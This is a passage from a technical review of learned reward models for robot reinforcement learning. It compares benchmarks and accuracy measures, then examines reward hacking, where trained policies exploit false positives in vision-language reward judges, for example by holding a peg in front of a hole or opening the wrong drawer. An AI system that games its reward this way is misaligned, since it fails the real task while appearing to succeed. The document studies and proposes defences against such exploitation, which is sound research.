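Here r̂ᵢ is the model's score for recording i, and rᵢ is the label. Suppose four recordings have labels of 5, 5, 3 and 1 on a five-point scale, and the model gives them 5, 4, 3 and 3. The errors are 0, 1, 0 and 2, so the MAE is 0.75. If all five labels were equally common, random guessing would give an MAE of 1.6, and answering 3 every time would give 1.2.

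Value-order correlation applies to models that score every frame. It measures how strongly the scores correlate with time in a recording of a successful run, since such a run usually gets closer to the goal over time. If four evenly spaced frames get scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, the correlation is 0.88. It would be 1 if the scores rose by the same amount from each frame to the next.

Kendall's tau compares different runs of the same task by their final scores. Without ties, it has the same formula as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Suppose a failure, a partial success and a full success get final scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If the partial and the full success both got 0.6, tau would be 2/3, or 0.67, because this version, called tau-a, counts tied pairs in the denominator but not in the numerator.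 A model with only five possible grades therefore loses credit whenever it gives the same grade to two runs that people rank differently.

A reward model can make serious errors and still have a low MAE. Suppose there are five successes, labelled 5, and five failures, labelled 1. Model A gives every success a 4 and every failure a 2, so its MAE is 1. Model B scores eight recordings perfectly but gives two of the failures a 5, so its MAE is 0.8. B has the lower MAE, but a robot that trains on its scores can receive the highest reward for failing. Tau is higher for A, at 1 compared with 0.6 for B over the 25 pairs of a success and a failure.

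Order correlation has a different weakness. A program that ignored the video and counted frames would get a perfect 1. To catch this, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, also played successful recordings backwards, which should make the scores fall. One of the models they tested, TOPReward, uses as its score the probability that a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) answers "true" when asked whether the run completes the task. On one set of simulated tasks, TOPReward's scores rose about as consistently on backward recordings as on forward ones.

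### RoboReward

Most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a model can't learn from them what failure looks like. The RoboReward project of January 2026 aimed to fill this gap. Lee and colleagues started with Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories, and created examples of failure from the successful ones in two ways.

The researchers relabelled videos by changing only the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if that was the instruction, a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. They also clipped videos to end early, without changing the instruction. A vision-language model then checked the new examples, and the researchers discarded those that failed the check. They also added rollouts from RoboArena,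 which include real failures with human progress scores.

All the examples use the same five-point rubric, which considers only how the run ends:

| Score | State at the end of the recording |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | The right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
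| 5 | Every requirement is met |

A robot that drops an object and picks it up again can still receive a score of 5. This may help explain why RoboReward's scores agreed poorly with human rankings of successful runs in the RoboGrade study.

The procedure yielded 54,135 examples. Lee and colleagues used 45,072 of them to train two reward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and kept 2,831 for a public test called RoboRewardBench. The test covers 14 types of robot, and none of its original tasks appear in the training data. A person checked every test label against the video, and the researchers removed any example that failed.

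The table gives the MAE for six of the 22 models tested, including the two Qwen3-VL models that RoboReward was built from.

| Model | Whole test | RoboArena rollouts | Other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.683 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.902 |
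| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 | 1.036 |

RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models, but the size of its advantage depends on the kind of failure. Training reduced its error by only 0.08 on the RoboArena rollouts, compared with 0.23 on the other recordings. Those recordings are demonstrations, and the researchers created any failures among them artificially, using the same method as for the training data.

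Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without any artificial failures. Its error on the whole test rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena stayed about the same, going from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that a general reward model needs failures from many scenes and robots, which RoboArena alone can't provide. This is plausible, but the artificial failures helped only with recordings that include artificial failures, and the benchmark has no real failures from other types of robot to test the conclusion on.

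Errors also varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed xArm. If the labels were evenly spread, answering 3 every time would give a lower error. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one group of recordings to 1.37 on another.

### Training policies with RoboReward

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. They used three simulated manipulation tasks from Robomimic and started each time from a policy already trained on demonstrations. They saved one reward model at several stages of its training, including before it began. For each saved version, they measured the MAE on held-out recordings, then trained a policy on the version's scores until the policy stopped improving. Accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69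 percent of the variation in performance.

The form of the reward mattered too. A learned reward that scored progress from 1 to 5 trained policies nearly as fast as the simulator's true success signal. A learned reward that only distinguished success from failure trained them considerably more slowly, although both rewards came from the same type of model and the same simulator labels.

They then trained a physical WidowX arm on two tasks that were not in RoboReward's training data, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling a drawer open. In one condition, a person gave a reward of 1 for each success. In the others, a reward model graded the end of each attempt from 1 to 5. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

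| Reward | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The model with the lower MAE trained the better policy on both tasks. This agrees with the simulation, but it covers only two reward models. Human rewards still worked best, although 20 trials are too few to establish the 10-point difference on the drawer task.

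### Robometer

In Robometer (March 2026), Liang and colleagues use failures differently, by also training the model on comparisons. The model receives two videos and an instruction, and learns to pick the video that follows the instruction better. This avoids having to put a number on failed runs, where progress can't be equated with elapsed time because the robot may make progress and then lose it.

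They generated these comparisons without asking people for new judgements:

- A successful run beats a failed run of the same task, and a run with more progress beats one with less.
- A run that carries out the instruction beats a run of some other task.
- A successful run beats a version of itself in which part of the video plays backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The training data consist of more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot, and some recordings of people.

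Robometer processes both videos together, so it can compare their details directly, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would score each video separately. On new recordings, tau was 0.64 with the joint method and 0.33 with separate scores.

For the main test, Liang and colleagues recorded new runs at three universities. None of the compared models had trained on these recordings, which included three body types new to Robometer. The paper reports 976 recordings in total, but a breakdown in its appendix lists 571, all from robots. The rest may be the videos of human hands that the paper also mentions.

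| Reward model | Order correlation | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |

(GVL shows a general vision-language model the frames in random order and asks how far along the task is in each. VLAC, which trained on 300,000 recordings, estimates the change in progress between two frames.)

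The paper's text gives Robometer's tau as 0.66, but its table gives 0.64. The version Liang and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2026 has the same mismatch. The table is probably right, because the results for the six groups of recordings average 0.643. Without ties, a tau of 0.64 means the model orders about 82 percent of pairs correctly. Part of Robometer's lead over RoboReward may come from ties, since RoboReward's scale has only five grades.

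### A high order correlation with a poor ranking

The paper's most useful result for choosing a measure comes from models that Liang and colleagues trained with parts of the method left out. They trained some of these models on their full data and tested them on the recordings from the three universities. They trained others on LIBERO data alone and tested them on LIBERO tasks that the models had not seen.

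| What the model learned from | Universities, order correlation | Universities, tau | LIBERO, order correlation | LIBERO, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful runs | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus comparisons without real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| The same, plus comparisons with real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The three models have almost the same order correlation on the university recordings. But the progress-only model orders only about 66 percent of pairs correctly, assuming no ties, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its training taught it how scores should rise during a success but didn't teach it to score failures lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, its final scores for successful and failed runs differed by only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.32 for the full model.

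On LIBERO, adding comparisons lowered order correlation from 0.96 to 0.90 but raised tau from 0.63 to 0.74. A researcher who used only order correlation would have rejected the change, even though it made the model better at ranking runs.

(The appendix gives slightly different averages for the progress-only model, 0.81 for order correlation and 0.29 for tau. One group of recordings, from a two-armed Trossen robot, had an order correlation of just 0.20 and pulls the average down. The gap between the two measures is wide either way.)

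Of the three kinds of comparison, the partly reversed videos contributed most. Removing them lowered tau on the university recordings from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing comparisons between different tasks lowered it to 0.56.

### Training policies with Robometer

Liang and colleagues first checked the LIBERO models on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. They chose tasks that a robot eventually masters from a plain success signal, so the test measured how fast policies learned, not how good they became. Policies learned faster with the full model than with versions that had parts left out, and they needed between a quarter and a half of the practice that the plain signal required.

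A physical Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The starting policy, π0, succeeded in 20 percent of 20 trials. After about 45 minutes of training, the success rate rose to 85 percent with Robometer's rewards and 55 percent with RoboReward's.

RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Of its 51 judgements of success during training, 45 were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were right. A judgement of success also ended the attempt, so the robot earned a high reward for the wrong object and lost time it could have used to find the bowl.

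In a harder task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20 to 70 percent, while RoboReward's left it at 20. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn had landed near the pot, so the robot moved on to the lid too early.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged RoboReward. Lee and colleagues designed it to grade finished attempts, but here it had to score attempts in progress and decide when to stop them. Robometer has a separate output for this purpose. Liang and colleagues also used the 4B version of RoboReward, which had the higher tau in their test, although the 8B version has a much lower MAE on RoboRewardBench. The result is good evidence that Robometer worked better in this set-up, but weaker evidence of how well either model would judge completed runs.

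Robometer also makes many errors at that job. On 100 recordings of seven tasks, it correctly classified 77 percent of the failures and 70 percent of the successes, averaged over the tasks. RoboReward 4B correctly classified 69 percent of the failures and 63 percent of the successes.

### Describing the video before judging it

General vision-language models are poor judges of failure because they tend to score videos as if the robot were doing what the instruction says. In an April 2026 example from *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to score each moment of a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", when the robot was actually folding it. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames, so it rewarded any movement.

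Their method, Describe & Assess, keeps the instruction away from the step that interprets the video. It needs no extra training and works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects in the scene. It sees the instruction at this point, so that it can name objects precisely enough, but the list also includes objects that have nothing to do with the task.
2. The model describes what happens in the video, using the list but not the instruction.
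3. A fresh query receives the instruction and the written description, but not the video. The model first writes down what success would look like, then scores each moment from 0 to 1 against that criterion.

The list of objects turned out to be essential. On Robometer's university recordings, asking a model directly for scores gave a tau of 0.49, and adding a written success criterion raised this to 0.56. Separating the description from the judgement then lowered it to 0.46, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered. With the list, it rose to 0.63. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text reports larger gains.)

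Memmel and colleagues also built a benchmark of 54 recordings, half of them failures, from 14 tasks on YAM robot arms. The tasks depend on small details, such as measuring out exactly 16 grams of coffee, building a tower of five blocks or pressing the Enter key. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, D&A had a tau of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for Robometer, 0.43 for RoboReward, 0.27 for GVL and 0.24 for TOPReward. Asking Gemini 3 Flash directly gave 0.44. The benchmark is small, though. If each task has two successes and two failures, there are 56 success-failure pairs to order, and D&A's lead over Robometer is about three pairs.

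The method also improves as general models improve. With GPT-6 Astra, it was the best on this benchmark, on RoboRewardBench and on Robometer's university recordings, where its tau was 0.71. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.73 on those recordings, against 0.64 for Robometer. Developers would have to retrain a robot-specific reward model for it to benefit from a better general model.

Robots trained with D&A's scores also performed well. A Franka arm had to put fruit in a bowl, but its starting policy kept reaching for an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10 percent of the time. After about 90 minutes of training with D&A, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which also gave high scores for picking up the cone, it succeeded 5 percent of the time. On two tasks with a pair of YAM arms, D&A's scores helped the researchers make better use of recorded runs of mixed quality. The success rate was 15 percentage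 points higher than with the best competing reward model on one task and 45 points higher on the other.

Scoring a description of the video instead of the video itself may lose details that are hard to put into words, such as exact distances. For example, knowing that a mug is on its plate isn't enough to tell whether it is within 30 mm of the centre, which was the success rule in one of the LIBERO tasks. Querying a large model several times per video is also slow and expensive.

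### When scores don't carry over

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues reported a much worse result for two of these models. They ran Robometer and VLAC on LIBERO and on MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks. Without further training, both models had order correlations close to zero. Both improved after training on 400 demonstrations from each benchmark, with some failed runs added for Robometer.

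| Reward model | LIBERO, before | LIBERO, after | MetaWorld, before | MetaWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| VLAC 8B | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Liang and colleagues list both simulators among Robometer's training data, so unfamiliarity with the benchmarks does not explain its poor results. They also report order correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 on held-out LIBERO and MetaWorld tasks, so the two studies contradict each other. Differences in camera views, image processing or how the researchers ran the model could be the cause, but nobody has shown which. A reward model's published score may not hold in another laboratory's set-up, so anyone planning to use one should first test it on recordings from their own robot.

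Wu and colleagues propose their own reward model, eVTA₀, which learns from a policy's own successes and failures instead of demonstrations. It estimates the probability that a run will succeed. The training target for the last frame is the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The target for each earlier frame is the model's own estimate for the next frame, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back through the run. They prove that, under ideal conditions, this training method gives the true probability of success for that policy.

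On new rollouts, eVTA₀ had a tau of 0.98 for LIBERO and 0.94 for MetaWorld, compared with 0.85 and 0.65 for Robometer after the extra training. The test suited eVTA₀ particularly well because its training rollouts came from the same kind of policy as the test rollouts.

They also trained policies on LIBERO with different rewards and the same amount of practice. On the long tasks, eVTA₀ raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, and Robometer lowered it by 13.8. Robometer's tau on these tasks was −0.16 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, while eVTA₀'s was 0.93. A tau of −0.16 would account for the drop, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 seems far too small to explain a gap of nearly 25 points in success rate.

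### Does offline accuracy predict training success?

The best evidence that a reward model's accuracy on recorded video predicts how well it trains policies is the correlation of 0.83 from Robomimic. Lee and colleagues varied the accuracy of one reward model and kept the rest of the set-up the same. However, their versions ranged from untrained to fully trained, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The held-out recordings also came from the same three tasks as the training data. The result supports rejecting a reward model with a high error, but it is weak evidence on whether a model with an MAE of 0.67 will train better policies than one with 0.69, or whether accuracy on one robot predicts training success on another.

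On physical robots, policies trained with the more accurate reward model usually performed better, but each study compared only a few models. The models also differed in ways other than accuracy. For instance, Robometer scores every frame while RoboReward gives one grade per attempt, and more frequent feedback could speed up learning even if both were equally accurate. The team that ran each comparison had also built the winning model, which did best on average in that team's own test of ranking or scoring. An independent group could provide stronger evidence by training policies with many reward models on the same tasks.

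It is also unclear which kind of accuracy matters. RoboReward 8B is well ahead of the 4B version by MAE on RoboRewardBench, but slightly behind it by tau on the university recordings. GPT-5 mini came second of 22 on RoboRewardBench, but GVL, which used the same model, had a tau of only 0.19 on the university recordings. Liang and colleagues attribute the good results of large models on RoboRewardBench to its five coarse labels and its focus on the end of the run. GVL's unusual practice of shuffling the frames may matter as much, since another general model had a tau of 0.49 on the same recordings when questioned directly.

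An inaccurate reward can still be useful. In the bowl task, the robot's success rate rose from 20 to 55 percent even though nearly nine out of ten of RoboReward's judgements of success were wrong. Training can also fail with accurate scores if researchers convert them into rewards badly. Suppose a robot can hover near the goal for 100 steps with a progress score of 0.8, or finish the task in 20 steps with an average score of 0.5. If the reward at each step is the score itself and later rewards count in full, hovering earns 80 and finishing earns 10. If the researchers subtract 1 from every score, hovering earns −20 and finishing earns −10, so finishing is better. MAE and tau would be the same in both cases because they measure the scores before conversion. Wu and colleagues subtract 1 from eVTA₀'s estimates for this reason, and Liang and colleagues did much the same with Robometer on the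 Franka arm.

A fixed set of recordings also can't cover the new behaviour that a policy develops as it trains. Wu and colleagues therefore retrained eVTA₀ on new rollouts as the policy improved. On physical robots, this raised the success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points over a fixed version of eVTA₀ trained on the same total set of rollouts.

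## When training exploits errors in the learned reward

As a policy develops new behaviour during training, it may encounter errors in its reward model that no recording revealed. The optimiser then makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even when the score is wrong. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high learned reward but fails at the task the reward was supposed to describe. Reward hacking can start from an error so rare that it barely affects the results of a test on recordings.

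### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a robot has to put a peg in a hole, and a reward model gives each run 1 if it classifies the run as a success and 0 otherwise. The developers test the model on 500 recorded successes and 500 recorded failures. It accepts 450 of the successes and 5 of the failures, so its false-positive rate, the share of failures it accepts, is 1 percent. In all five accepted failures, the robot holds the peg in front of the hole, and from the camera's angle the peg seems to be inside.

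A new policy trains on this reward. At first it succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and about 1 percent of its failures are of the kind the model wrongly accepts. The model accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 10 failures, so more than half of the rewards go to failures.

With practice, the robot can hold the peg in front of the hole every time, which always earns a reward of 1. Inserting the peg is harder. If insertion works in 60 percent of attempts and the model labels 90 percent of successful insertions as successes, trying to insert the peg earns 0.54 on average, so the best policy under the learned reward never inserts it.

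| Runs | Successes | Failures | Failures accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test recordings | 500 | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Early training | 10 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Late training | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

The reward model is the same in all three rows, but its false-positive rate depends on the runs it scores, and training changes those runs. Even if the model had rejected all 500 recorded failures, its false-positive rate on similar failures could be as high as 0.6 percent, and its rate on kinds of failure missing from the recordings would be unknown. The grid-world networks that gave high rewards to cells outside the training data had the same weakness.

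### Why false positives do more harm

Two measures separate the errors a reward model can make:

precision = accepted successes / all accepted runs

recall = accepted successes / all successes

On the recordings in the example, precision is 99 percent and recall is 90 percent. In early training, recall is still 90 percent, but precision drops to 47 percent because failures are now much more common than successes.

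If the error rates were the same for every kind of behaviour, a policy with success rate s would earn an average reward of

f + (recall − f) × s

where f is the false-positive rate. As long as recall is higher than f, a policy that succeeds more often earns more. Errors of this kind slow training down without changing which policy is best. The peg example goes wrong because the false positives all belong to one behaviour, which the robot can learn to repeat.

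Evenly spread false positives are still more harmful than false negatives early in training. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a model with 50 percent recall and no false positives rewards 5 successes, while a model with perfect recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate rewards all 10 successes and about 50 failures. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) tested this by flipping rewards at random during training, and found that false positives hurt learning much more than false negatives. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), agents whose extra reward for following instructions contained false positives learned more slowly than agents without the extra reward.

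False negatives are not harmless either, because they weaken the learning signal, as Lee and colleagues note.

### A rising reward with no success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) shows reward hacking on a simulated robot that had to put a nut on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, judged from the video so far whether the task was complete. The reward from these judgements rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five repetitions.

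The model's error rates help explain this. Among clips from successful demonstrations, it accepted 5.3 percent of those where the task was still unfinished but only 0.6 percent of those where it was complete. Recall − f in the formula above is therefore negative, so a policy that finished the task more often would receive less reward.

Demo2Reward addresses errors in the learned reward by rewriting the vision-language model's instruction before the policy trains, leaving the model itself unchanged. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations, with each moment labeled as task complete or incomplete. The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning, each one step longer than the last. Most of these clips show an unfinished task, so they can serve as examples of failure.

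A second vision-language model then sees a demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the reward model misjudged. It proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one only if it improves the score

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

This score weights false positives so heavily that cutting the false-positive rate by 1 percentage point counts as much as raising recall by 100 points. An instruction that rejects everything therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers from such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten times, with 100 proposals each, and kept the best result.

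| Simulated task | Unfinished clips accepted, before | After | Finished clips accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Can in a container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

The zeros come from the same clips that the search used to choose the instructions, so the error rates on new clips are probably higher. The policies are a better test. For these, the model judged each run only once, at the end. The rewritten instructions led to better policies on both the can and the square-nut tasks, even though recall on the square nut fell by four fifths. On four other simulated tasks, including the nut on a peg, the method raised success rates by up to 40 percent over the original instructions.

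On a physical Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot, policies trained with the rewritten instruction did about as well as those trained on a hand-made success rule. After about 100 attempts, their success rate was 20 percent higher than that of policies trained with the original instruction. This comparison covers one task and three training runs per reward.

Some of the new instructions fit the demonstrations better than the task. One instruction for closing a box also required the robot to lift the box off the table, which was not part of the task. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could overfit to a few demonstrations and fail if the scene looks different during training.

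### High precision on the wrong videos

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a reward model needs high precision to avoid reinforcing false positives, and enough recall to guide learning. The paper's policies train inside a world model, a network that predicts video of what a robot's actions would do. A reward model judges the predicted videos, so the policy can practise without the robot moving.

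They measured precision and recall on about 10,000 simulator recordings for each of four sets of LIBERO tasks. The table shows these figures for two of the sets, along with the success rates of policies in the simulator before and after training in a world model whose own training data did not include the tasks.

| Tasks | Reward model | Precision | Recall | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
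| New objects | Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% | 46.4% | 46.0% |
| New objects | Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| New goals | Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% | 52.2% | 56.8% |
| New goals | Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% | 52.2% | 61.8% |

The policies improved most where precision was lowest, but precision can still matter because the world model also affects the result. It predicted the new objects badly, and a reward model that is accurate on simulator recordings can't correct a video of something that wouldn't happen. Precision therefore has to be high on the videos that the policy will produce. The result for Robometer on the new goals may also be partly luck, since Robometer added only 1 percentage point and Qwen3-VL added 6 when the world model had seen ten demonstrations of these tasks.

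A small classifier trained on ten demonstrations shows the danger more clearly. It accepted almost no runs at a strict threshold of 0.9, so Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5 to give the policy some rewards. Average success over the four sets then fell from 43.4 to 31.7 percent. A strict threshold can work well with a better model. *VLAW* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the model's probability for "yes" is above 0.8, which produced far fewer false positives on 40 human-labelled runs.

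To filter out some false positives, Wang and colleagues also replay the actions from every apparent success in the world model with different random noise. They discard the run if the reward model judges the replay a failure. This check raised average success in simulation from 49.4 to 52.3 percent. It catches successes that depend on a chance error in the predicted video, but a reward model that always mistakes a peg in front of the hole for an inserted one would probably make the same mistake on the replay.

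On a physical arm, the full method raised the success rate on four tasks from 50.0 to 71.7 percent, with 120 trials each before and after. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment without the second check, so it does not show how much the filtering contributed.

### Measuring the gap between reward and success

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, measure how far a learned reward departs from true success during training. They pause training every 5,000 steps and run the current policy, or checkpoint, ten times. For each checkpoint they record s, the share of runs that succeed according to the simulator, and r̃, the average learned reward after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. The late-stage gap is

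H = (mean of r̃) − (mean of s)

with both means taken over the last 25 percent of checkpoints. A large positive gap means that the reward is high and success is low. They also take the 20 percent of checkpoints with the highest learned reward and calculate the true success rate among them.

The table shows their results for a simulated arm that had to close a microwave. It compares their own reward model, Dream2Reward, with Robo-Dopamine, which estimates progress step by step.

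| Measure | Dream2Reward | Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the late-stage gap | 0.001 | 0.222 |
| True success among the highest-reward checkpoints | 1.00 | 0.005 |

Someone who used Robo-Dopamine's scores to choose the best checkpoint would almost certainly have chosen a policy that could not close the microwave.

The gap alone is easy to misread. Robo-Dopamine's gap here is 0.222, but its policies did not learn the task and almost always failed. The gap can't be larger than the rescaled reward, and it depends on how the researcher rescales the reward. Errors can also cancel out. If two checkpoints have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 but success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, the gap is zero even though the reward ranks them in the wrong order. This error is visible in the success rate of the highest-reward checkpoint, which is 0.2.

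Dream2Reward avoids some false positives by scoring movement instead of progress. It learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change over the next half second, then compares this prediction with what happened. Both changes are lists of numbers from an image network, which the method treats as arrows. The score is

cos(angle between the arrows) × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

where m is the length of the shorter arrow divided by the length of the longer one. A movement in the right direction but twice as large as expected has m = 0.5 and scores 0.35. If the robot stalls when it should be moving, m is close to 0 and the score is about −0.3, even if the robot is near its goal.

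Zhang and colleagues also tested the reward models on four tasks with a physical robot, using 200 trials per method. The robot succeeded in 34.5 percent of trials with Dream2Reward, 28 percent with Robometer, 22.5 percent with Robo-Dopamine and 17 percent without a learned reward. The difference between Dream2Reward and Robometer is within the margin of error. The robot learned from a fixed set of recordings, so it could not try new behaviour during training and be rewarded for it. The results show that the learned reward was useful, but they are a weak test of whether a robot could exploit errors in it.

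### General models as the only reward

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test. Robots started with random movements and had no demonstrations or success signal, so they could learn only from a reward model. Of the 40 tasks, 34 were in simulation and 6 were on a physical robot. Each physical task had only one training run.

The researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, describes what has changed in the video at each step before it estimates progress. Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for robots trained with GPT-5.

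For each task, the researchers plotted perceived success, the average of the highest progress score in each run, against true success. The plot separates two reasons for failure. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has exploited the reward. If both are low, the scores correctly reflect the failure but give the robot too little guidance. GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly failed in the first way, and SOLE-R1 mostly failed in the second.

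The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts from simulation and physical robots by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. That cause was the reward model wrongly detecting success in 42 percent of failures with GPT-5, 38 percent with Gemini 3 Pro and 35 percent with Gemini Robotics-ER, against 9 percent with SOLE-R1. For example, a model might mistake a hidden object for a lifted one. These figures are shares of reviewed failures, not of tasks in which a robot exploited the reward. If the researchers split the rollouts evenly among the four models, each percentage is based on only about 25 rollouts.

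SOLE-R1's conservative approach led it to miss some events. Its most common error, at 34 percent, was failing to detect a brief contact or change, such as a button being pressed.

Training on realistic failures made the model harder to exploit. Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations, so that the robot went off course and sometimes recovered. When they left these runs out and trained only on successful videos with some parts reversed, reward hacking increased substantially. Reversed videos show lost progress but not failures such as a gripper hovering beside a handle without pulling it.

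### When success and exploitation rise together

A large gap between reward and success is easy to see, but the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues are a harder case. They trained the policies in simulation before running them on the physical arm. In simulation, Robometer's rewards raised success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points.

Robometer had looked accurate on the starting policy's runs. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer run, it scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Wrong-drawer runs made up only 17 percent of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

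Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalizes moving too far from the starting policy:

share after training ∝ share before × E[exp(r/β)]

Here E is the average over the starting policy's runs with a given outcome, r is the learned reward, and a smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. The average reward was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, but only 0.32 for all runs because most failures made little progress.

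If every run received the average reward for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to roughly 30 percent of runs, and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to roughly 23 percent. Both would replace runs in which the robot achieved very little. Training on a reward model can therefore make wrong-drawer failures more common even when the model ranks successes above them.

This suggests a check before training, in which the researcher runs the starting policy, labels each outcome, and compares the average learned reward for wrong-object failures with the average for the runs those failures could replace. Luo and colleagues ran nine simulated studies, and the check correctly predicted in all of them whether these failures would increase. They made seven of the predictions before training. In a stacking task, the check predicted an increase in only one of three arrangements of the cubes.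 Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

The check took between 120 and 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. On a physical robot, a person can label the outcomes from video. At the rate Sandhu and colleagues measured, 120 runs would take about eight hours. The check can't detect a trick that the starting policy never performs, such as one the robot discovers halfway through training.

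In simulation, Luo and colleagues could also repair the reward without labels. After each run, they put every object the instruction did not name back in its original place, made new images of the scene and scored those, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earned extra reward. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for policies trained on the original reward, and both succeeded about equally often.

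### Plotting the reward against an independent check

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises logging real task results separately from the training reward. The researcher pauses training at regular intervals, runs the current policy and records both the learned reward and whether each run succeeded. If both curves rise, the reward is at least leading the policy towards the task. If the reward keeps rising while success stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the learned reward. The researcher can't distinguish these cases from the reward curve alone, because the optimiser pushes it up in both.

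The check is useful only if it doesn't make the same errors as the reward model. In simulation, the check can use the objects' positions, which a video reward model doesn't receive. On a physical robot, an automatic check may also be easy to exploit. For the lid-on-pot task, Gumbsch and colleagues counted a run as a success if the gripper ended within a few centimetres of a target position, so a robot that dropped the lid on the way could pass.

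A person who watches the robot can often judge it better, so the independent check can be a user rating. The researcher learns more about the reward by comparing it with ratings of the same runs than by having people rate only the finished robot. If the model gives high rewards to runs that people call failures, the model, the people or both are wrong, and the videos will usually show which. Large errors take few ratings to find. For example, if the learned reward implies that nearly every run succeeds but a person sees ten failures in ten runs, the true success rate is unlikely to be above 31 percent.

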